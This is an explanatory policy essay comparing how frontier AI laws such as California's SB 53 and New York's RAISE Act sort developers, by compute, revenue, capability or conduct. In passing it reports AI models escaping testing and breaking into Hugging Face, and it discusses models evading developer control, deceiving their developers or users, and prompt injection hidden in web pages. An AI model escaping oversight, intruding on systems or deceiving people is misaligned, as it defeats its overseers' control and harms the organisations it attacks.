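# Should regulation treat all frontier AI developers the same way?

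## What does it mean to treat AI developers the same or differently?

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few such companies, and each of their systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for them (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress has not settled on a law, and one of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, was still being rewritten at the start of December 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anyone who drafts such a law has to decide whether to give every developer the same duties or to give some more than others, and on what grounds.

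### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines frontier AI systems as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced systems. The frontier moves under this definition, so a leading model from 2024 is now behind it, even though the model can still do everything it could do then.

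*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses an older definition based on danger: frontier models are foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Toner and Fist, who drew on a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that the two definitions come to cover different models over time, because a fixed danger threshold will eventually include models far behind the state of the art. They thought the moving definition was more workable. They divided it into a "thin" frontier, limited to models with unprecedented abilities or scale, and a "thicker" one that also includes models somewhat behind.

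Even for the United States in late 2026, the list of frontier developers is not quite settled. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names six signatories of the White House accord on AI safety controls: SpaceX (the parent of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving out Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, gives five. That fits the "roughly five frontier labs" in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), though that report may mean a different five. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists five companies that have agreed to let a federal body test their models before release, and its list includes Microsoft but not Meta, alongside Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan allowed for five to ten American firms. China has several more developers. *The California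 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the frontier examples of March 2025.

### The harms, and what "risk" means

The American rules target a short list of severe harms. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*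 (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court halt a model over a near-term danger of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

Other lists are longer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, CSIS found. The updated FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains its own more powerful successor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

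No disclosed incident had come near these thresholds by November 2026, and Baker Botts knew of none that had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But smaller incidents have happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed.

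Risk, in the sense that most of this debate relies on, is likelihood times severity:

risk = (chance that the harm happens in a given period) × (size of the harm if it does)

A hypothetical incident that would kill 10,000 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has an expected loss of ten lives a year. So does one that would kill 100 people and has a one-in-ten chance. Many people would still fear the first more. Statutes rarely use this calculation. SB 53 sets a minimum for each factor ("foreseeable and material" for likelihood, 50 casualties or $1 billion for severity) and treats everything above both minimums as catastrophic. One reason is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an event from past frequencies if it has never occurred. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to measure these risks, and that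 reducing the uncertainty is perhaps the main task of regulation for now. Lawmakers therefore rely on facts they can observe, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or annual spending.

### Four places where treatment can differ

"The same rule for everyone" can refer to four separate parts of a law. Coverage determines which companies the law applies to. Duties are what those companies must do, such as test their models, publish a safety framework, and report incidents. Supervision is how closely officials or auditors check whether they comply. Penalties are the consequences if they don't.

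A law can treat developers the same in some respects and differently in others, as SB 53 does. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The section on civil penalties also names only these larger developers, so a smaller frontier developer that reports late breaks the same rule as a large one but does not face the same fine of up to $1 million.

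New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duties on every developer it covers but allows larger fines for repeat violations. It applies only to large frontier developers and gives all of them 72 hours to report, and the maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Supervision is the hardest of the four to judge from a statute because it depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a proposed federal framework that would require a government body to evaluate models before release. If the evaluators miss the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the requirement works only to the extent that the body has the people and tools to finish on time. An agency with too few inspectors has to choose which developers to inspect first, so even a uniform law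 ends up treating developers differently, by criteria the agency sets.

Identical rules can also burden some developers much more than others. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) objects that the EU AI Act imposes the same conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets the legal requirements, on multinationals and university research groups. Large firms can absorb the cost and may even gain from it, because it keeps competitors out. This criticism applies less to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which, according to CSIS, set basic obligations for all providers and four more for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

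### Size, capability and conduct

A law that does differentiate needs a ground for it, and three are available.

Regulators can differentiate between AI developers by their size, their models' capabilities or their conduct. They can measure size by revenue, headcount or research budget, and capabilities directly through test results or indirectly through training compute. They can judge conduct by, for example, whether a developer finished its tests before release, let auditors in, reported incidents promptly and kept to its own safety framework.

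Laws labelled "risk-based" mostly use size and capability. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California on how to scope such rules, list four natural bases for a threshold: properties of the developer (such as headcount), the cost of training, properties of the model, and its impact on the public. Developers' behaviour is not on that list or among the alternative criteria they describe in the EU AI Act, which include parameter count, data, training cost, energy use, benchmark results and number of users. This is a real omission because risk depends on how likely a harm is as well as how severe it could be. Capability is a good guide to severity but only a partial guide to likelihood, which also depends on precautions, and these can differ greatly between developers with equally capable models.

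Treatment is conduct-based when a company's record changes the terms that apply to it, so that a company with a bad record has more obligations, gets inspected more often or faces a higher penalty for the same act. New York's higher fine for later violations is a mild case. A law that penalises every violation in the same way is not conduct-based, because the same terms apply to every company whatever its record.

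Stronger versions exist as proposals or in other fields. Toner and Fist cite the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which online companies can be liable for users' infringements but get a safe harbour (legal protection, usually from liability) if they can show responsible behaviour, such as a working system for taking down copyrighted material. A scheme by Dean Ball, which the online post *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises, would apply this idea to AI. Private bodies would certify developers and audit them yearly. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over other people's misuse of their models, unless they acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Although their thresholds ignore conduct, Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory incident reporting if it tests enough before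 release and publishes a summary.

### Three imaginary developers

Three invented companies make it easier to see what each approach does. None of them stands for a real firm.

| Imaginary developer | Annual revenue | Models | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Admits auditors; reports incidents within three days |
| B | $40 billion | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Ships before it has finished its tests; reports incidents after sixty days |
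| C | $60 million | One open-weight model, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, that matches what A sold half a year earlier | Not specified |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run or alter it.

A law that classifies developers by size or by training compute groups A and B together and excludes C. SB 53 uses both measures, and C meets neither threshold. If officials classified developers by test results instead, C would be close to A and B, only six months behind. C is not a frontier developer under the "thin" definition of the frontier, but it probably is under the "thicker" one. If A's older model was already dangerous, C's model is too.

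A and B differ only in conduct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without any precautions a model like theirs would have a 1% chance per year of contributing to an incident with 1,000 deaths, which is ten expected deaths a year. If A's precautions prevent nine in ten such incidents, its expected deaths fall to one a year. If B's prevent half, its expected deaths fall to five. This fivefold difference comes entirely from likelihood, because severity is the same for both. Whether real developers differ by anything close to that much is an empirical question.

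B's sixty days would miss both the California and New York deadlines, assuming the law requires B to report the incident, while A meets both. B's fine could still be trivial, since $1 million is 0.0025 per cent of its $40 billion annual revenue, or about thirteen minutes' worth. For C, the same fine would be 1.7 per cent of annual revenue, or six days' worth.

C is a realistic case. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Within weeks Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a model called Kimi K3 and made all of its weights public, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Moonshot's revenue and training compute may differ from C's, but both developers released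 their models openly and cannot recall them.

### The two positions

Supporters of a uniform rule hold that all frontier developers should have the same duties, supervision and penalties. They argue that a dangerous capability is equally dangerous whoever trained the model, and that a company with a good record remains free to act differently next time. CSIS cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep its Mythos model from general release over security concerns, arguing that no authority could have compelled that choice and that another company might have chosen otherwise for commercial reasons. A uniform rule also produces reports that the public can compare, and the California legislature's findings in SB 53 call for reporting that is mandatory, standardised and objective. On this view, A and B should follow the same rules, and B should face the same penalty for its late reports as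 A would for the same delay. Some supporters would also include C, and could cite the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future.

Supporters of differentiated treatment start from proportionality. Obligations should be commensurate with risk, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, and light enough that organisations have the resources to comply. The findings in SB 53 also support this side, since they mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier and developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. Many supporters would differentiate only by size and capability, which means a lighter regime for C and the same heavy one for A and B. Others want conduct to count as well. They argue that officials have limited time and should spend more of it on B than on A, and that B would have a reason to finish its tests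 if careful behaviour earned a developer fewer inspections or some protection from liability.

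## What should decide which developers are covered and which are exempt?

A law on frontier AI needs a trigger, the fact that brings a developer under its rules. Lawmakers can choose from three kinds. A model-based trigger is a property of the model, such as the training compute that went into it. A use-based trigger is what people use the system for, such as screening job applicants. An entity-based trigger is a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. The choice matters even to people who want a uniform rule, because that rule would treat only the covered developers the same way.

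### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is by far the most common trigger in AI policy so far. Most of the operations it counts have traditionally come from pretraining, the phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Researchers usually estimate the operations in that phase with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

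Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, estimated that leading models are trained on around 15 trillion tokens of text. With that much text, a model needs about 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for its training to reach 10^26 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many.

Compute is a proxy for risk, since running more operations isn't dangerous in itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists its advantages. More compute generally means better performance, "with occasional surprising leaps", and no developer can train a model without it. It is an objective number that a developer can estimate before training and an outsider can verify afterwards. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts universities,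 individual researchers and small companies. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers can prepare for the law if they know before training that it will apply to them. If they find out only after release, it is too late to follow a rule about training data.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper over time, so the bill would eventually cover far more than frontier models. Legislators then added a requirement that the compute also cost at least $100 million.

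Neither number came from research on danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose paper makes a detailed case against model-based triggers, found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws use proxies all the time, but they argue that this one was already poor.

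### How compute thresholds fail

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at both.

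Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They cite a Microsoft paper that estimates o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, though they warn the figure could be mistaken. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would use less than a tenth of the threshold's training compute, excluding reinforcement learning. A few months after o1-mini's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

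Reasoning models also improve when they get more time to think about a question, so two users of the same model can get different levels of capability depending on how much computing they pay for. A training threshold doesn't count the computing a model does while answering, which is called inference compute.

Even training compute has become hard to define. When policymakers first proposed thresholds, roughly 99 per cent of it went into pretraining. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share of later phases at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected it to rise. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a statute would have to settle:

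- Developers train on synthetic data, which is text that other models have generated. Should the compute that produced this text count?
- Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved checkpoint. Should the repeated work count twice? What about an experimental technique that used a lot of compute and improved nothing?
- Future models may go on learning after release. If all their operation counts as training, any popular model will cross the line sooner or later.
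- A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful successor with little compute. Should the law cover the successor because of its origin?

Each of these questions has more than one reasonable answer, and the answer can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, repeats 1 × 10^25 after a crash, and uses another 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. Counting only the pretraining gives 8 × 10^25, which is below SB 1047's threshold, but counting all three gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. Two states with the same number in their statutes could therefore treat the same model differently.

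*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends the broad count, which includes all of a project's technical costs and compute upstream of the final system. This closes some loopholes but burdens developers who build on other people's work. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) give the example of a DeepSeek model based on Meta's open-weight Llama. They estimate that the final training run probably cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, so they have a stake in how costs are counted, but the accounting problem is real. The broad count could attribute Meta's costs to a startup, while the narrow one could record almost no cost for a very capable model.

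Developers also have a reason to pick whichever way of counting keeps them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the US requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

A threshold for single models also doesn't account for what several models can do together. Developers are working on systems in which many models divide up a task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer that removes dangerous biological data from its most powerful model but leaves some in a weaker model. Each might be acceptable alone, but someone with access to both could do much more.

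All of these problems let dangerous systems escape, but over time a fixed threshold also catches too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. By late November 2026 the leading models were at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If that figure is right, frontier developers have kept adding compute, despite Caputo's warning in 2025 that the gains from larger pretraining runs might be running out. Frontier developers are then easy to catch. Other developers are harder to sort, because a model at 10^25 could be a harmless product or the next o1-mini, and no compute threshold would separate the two, even if officials raised it.

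### Dangerous capabilities as a trigger

Lawmakers could skip the proxy and cover any model that shows a dangerous property, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon or a tendency to deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers disagree about how to measure such properties and about which results should cause alarm. They add that the properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

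Their most important objection is that if a bad test result brings a developer under the law, the developer is better off not running the test. Developer B, from the imaginary example in the previous section, ships its models before it has finished testing them, so it would have less evidence to trigger the law than an equally capable developer that tests thoroughly. Discouraging testing would be especially harmful now, because the public relies on developers' own research for much of what it knows about these risks.

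The incentive is weaker if someone else runs the tests. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can reproduce the results of risk evaluations but may be unable to check the size of a training dataset. But a government body can't test every model, so it needs some more easily checked fact for deciding which models to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't entirely rule out a capability trigger. They say in a note that it might be reasonable to cover any developer whose system clearly exhibits certain highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft the provision cautiously.

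### Use as a trigger

Use-based regulation leaves developers free to experiment and puts the duties on particular applications. Its supporters think this is better for innovation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt it, citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. It applied to developers, distributors and business users. A company that advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad, might have had to write both a plan and an assessment.

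HB 1709 was a civil rights bill, so its breadth doesn't prove that every use-based rule would be this burdensome. A narrow rule about the design of pathogens, for example, would affect far fewer people, but a terrorist would not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. Use-based rules also come too late for harms that originate in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users will generally struggle to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. For the catastrophic harms that frontier laws target, a use-based trigger therefore mostly puts duties on people who are unwilling or unable to prevent them.

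### The company as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies. They argue first that rules about models don't address risks that have little to do with the properties of any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

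Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that even the safety of a model depends on what the company keeps doing. Users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and attackers hide instructions in web pages that AI agents read. Someone, usually the developer, has to monitor the system and respond. They conclude that safety is often more a property of the systems and processes around a model than of the model itself.

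Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating frontier AI is much more like regulating banks than regulating drugs. American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions, with requirements that depend on characteristics such as size, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug regulation applies to each product. A drug takes years to develop, and once it has shipped, the company's actions don't usually make it more dangerous.

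The comparison works well for a developer that runs its models on its own servers, because the developer can change a model or its safeguards at any time. It works less well for open-weight models. A developer can't recall published weights, so its later conduct makes little difference to that model. In this respect an open-weight model is closer to a drug, and testing it before release makes more sense than continuously supervising the company.

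The last part of the argument is that regulating companies is more practical than regulating models. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. The law also wouldn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. It could instead require the company to report regularly on any major new capability it finds in any of its systems. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* likewise suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families", since two closely related models will often behave alike.

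Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. Only research towards broadly capable models counts, so an insurer's spending on claims software would not. They say lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold. They also describe a hybrid in which training one very large model brings the whole company under the law. California's SB 53 resembles this, since training a model with more than 10^26 operations subjects its developer to duties such as whistleblower protection.

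One objection to the proposal that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Courts can "pierce the veil" and look past a company that exists only on paper, and banking regulators have tests for common control. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt at evasion would also be easy to spot. This seems right, and SB 53 already counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Accounting may be a bigger problem than evasion, because a large technology company uses the same chips for research and for serving customers, and the statute would have to say how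 to divide the cost.

The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread until companies spending far less than $1 billion can produce them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks, so society will need an entity-based regime for them anyway. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone behind the frontier. A second entity-based regime might work if there are only a few such companies. If there are many, governments might consider restricting the possession of powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about investing in making critical infrastructure resilient. Their reply therefore justifies regulating A and B but leaves open what to do about C, the small open-weight developer.

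### The California report's four thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for and then choose a threshold that fits that purpose. The four kinds of threshold they describe all have precedents in other areas of law.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Employers with at most 10 staff are exempt from some injury records | Generally undesirable in a generic form |
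| Cost | Training compute | Clean air permits for plants that emit over 100 or 250 tons a year | Should not be used alone |
| Model | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, but which tests can officials trust? |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but data may be missing, especially for open models |

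Bommasani and colleagues disagree with Ball and Ramakrishnan, who published a few weeks later, less than it seems about developer thresholds. Their objection is to customary measures of business size. By headcount, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI would be large. Measuring spending on frontier AI research avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't resolve their other example, DeepSeek, which they describe as a small entity with a hugely influential model.

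Bommasani and colleagues also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them. An earlier New York rule on AI did this, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Compute has an advantage here because data centre operators may be able to confirm how much a developer used. They therefore see compute as a useful initial filter, an easy way to find the developers that deserve a closer look. They want regulators to be able to adjust the compute threshold or replace it with a different measure.

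### Which triggers catch A, B and C

Suppose developers A and B each spend well over $1 billion a year on AI research, while developer C spends $200 million and trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Trigger | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Over 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Over $500 million in annual revenue | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
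| Over $1 billion a year in AI research | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Dangerous results in an outside test | Covered if its model shows them | Covered if its model shows them | Covered if A's model of six months ago would have shown them |
| Use in hiring or lending | Depends on customers | Depends on customers | Depends on whoever runs the model |

C is exempt whenever the trigger is high enough to spare ordinary startups. The 10^25 threshold does cover C, but it also covers many models that nobody is worried about. Even then, C's next model might fall below 10^25 if C trained it on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation.

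None of these triggers separates A from B, which differ only in conduct. Lawmakers who want to treat them differently have to make the duties, the supervision or the penalties depend on conduct.

### Should smaller developers and followers be exempt?

A large company can have mediocre models, and a company with little revenue can have models close to the best, so exempting small developers is different from exempting those behind the frontier. The argument for exempting small developers is mostly about the cost of compliance, and the argument for exempting those behind the frontier is mostly about how dangerous their models are, though people on both sides often conflate the two.

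If compliance costs $2 million a year in lawyers, staff and tests, it takes 0.005 per cent of A's revenue and 3.3 per cent of C's. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of exploiting this difference. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks calls the company's strategy "regulatory capture", saying it uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with. Sacks also predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints.

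Part of his criticism is only about where the line should be. In October 2026 he discussed a draft federal safety bill that he attributes to Anthropic. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that a line at 10^25 operations would eventually take in most of Silicon Valley. Given Kumar and Manning's forecast, he has a point that the line would cover more companies over time, though perhaps not most of Silicon Valley.

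The startup investors Appenzeller and Perault similarly want revenue to decide which developers are covered, because a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. They estimate that up to 90 per cent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, so a startup can spend heavily long before it earns anything. But they suggest that a threshold of $100 billion in revenue, from a Texas proposal, would probably still separate startups from larger companies. That threshold would exempt both A and B, which have $40 billion each, so a threshold chosen only for ability to pay can exempt every frontier developer.

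Supporters of open models worry more specifically that closed-model developers stand to gain if their open competitors face more scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Researchers could also lose out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, since scientists can modify and study open models more freely. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked the US government in a July 2026 letter to leave open weights unrestricted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

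Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The analogy is loose because opening a restaurant doesn't take hundreds of millions of dollars, but that difference arguably helps Kahn's case. C's hypothetical $2 million compliance cost is only 1 per cent of its research budget, so compute is a much higher barrier to entry than compliance. Delay could hurt developers more than the cost of compliance. If a model is out of date within months, two months in a testing queue would use up a good part of its commercial life. These are guesses with invented numbers, and both those who make the entrenchment charge and those who reject it also argue mostly from predictions.

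The objection to any exemption based on company size is that the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A person who wants to build a weapon needs only one capable model, whether its developer had $40 billion in sales or $60 million. An open-weight model from a small company may even carry more risk than an equally capable closed one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons in a statement the company published in July 2026: guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, nobody can easily monitor their use, and the developer can't take them back. He said he didn't want a ban, but asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with a complete exemption for less capable ones such as those from startups and academia.

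Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post on X in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed to the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and said that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He also cited Anthropic's more recent proposals for government testing, under which frontier models would face more rigorous tests than less advanced ones.

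The logic is sound as long as the line moves with the frontier. A fixed line at 10^25, which Sacks attacks, gives challengers no such advantage once they have crossed it. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, so the advantage would fade just as a challenger became a serious competitor. That is a sensible safety policy, but it would help competition less than he suggests in his post. His two statements also rely on the two rival definitions of the frontier, since "sufficiently capable" refers to a fixed level of danger while "frontier" moves with the best current model.

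How much this matters depends on how quickly followers catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic said in its statement that the Chinese frontier, helped by distillation, is "within a few months" of the American one. The release of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that prompted the industry letter, fits these estimates.

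If a law covers only the leading developers, an exempt developer may publish a model with the same dangerous capability roughly four to seven months after the first covered developer does. The delay is still useful, because officials who have tested the first model know what to expect from the later one, and companies can repair software that it could attack. Four months is enough to fix many software flaws, but it is far too short for biology, where Amodei thinks defence against a weaponised virus would take years even in the best case. An exemption for followers is therefore easier to justify for cyber risks than for biological ones.

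The lag also shows that the disputed group is small, because these figures describe the best open-weight models and most startups are far behind them. Lawmakers can exempt those startups with almost no loss of safety, provided that the exemption depends on what a model can do and not on its developer's revenue. C's model would then have to be tested before release, while A and B would also have the company-wide duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. Lawmakers could use compute as the first screen and let officials call in a model like o1-mini that falls below the threshold. If the government ran the tests at its own expense, C would avoid much of the fixed cost, though it would still have to wait for the result.

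Such a law would still not bind a Chinese developer that releases its weights from abroad. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation with China against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

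## How do the laws and bills of 2026 sort developers?

California, New York and Illinois all sort frontier developers by the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union sets its compute threshold ten times lower and has no revenue threshold. At the start of December 2026, Congress had several bills before it but had not passed any into law. The strongest would let federal officials block a model's release, which none of the three state laws allows.

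### California's two tiers

The lower tier of *California SB 53* (2025) covers every company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

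Companies above the revenue line are in the upper tier, which adds the expensive duties. Their safety frameworks must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds they test for, the precautions they take when a model crosses one, their use of outside testers, and the security of their unreleased models. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Their transparency reports must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and they must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

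A whistleblower can sue a developer in either tier, but the state can fine only those in the upper tier. The revenue threshold leaves a gap, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet would fall in the lower tier, however capable its model, and would not have to publish a safety framework.

SB 53 also settles some of the questions about counting compute that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Its total includes reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute out of pretraining. A company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, enough compute itself to cross the threshold, so a startup that makes small changes to someone else's huge open-weight model isn't covered. But the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. For the imaginary developer whose broadest count was 1.1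 × 10^26, whether the law applies depends on whether synthetic data counts, since the total without it is only 9 × 10^25.

The frontier has moved far past 10^26 operations, and the legislature expected its thresholds to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still describe the frontier and, in the upper tier, "well-resourced" developers. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could check. Its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

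### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current form comes from an amending bill that the Senate printed in January 2026, which repeats California's definitions and tiers almost word for word. Frontier developers of any size must publish the short transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours, so The Paypers' description of the Act as a law for large developers only is accurate just for the main fines.

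New York puts a new office in charge, inside the state department that supervises banks and insurers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement there, naming its main owners and contact persons, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The bill doesn't make the filing depend on any judgment about safety, so the system is a register rather than a licence. The penalty for not registering is mild, at $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share.

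New York's office can also write rules that require more reporting or publication, so the state can tighten its requirements without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports there, but SB 53 lets it make rules only about which federal reporting requirements can substitute for the state's own. New York's amending bill, however, has no section on whistleblowers, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

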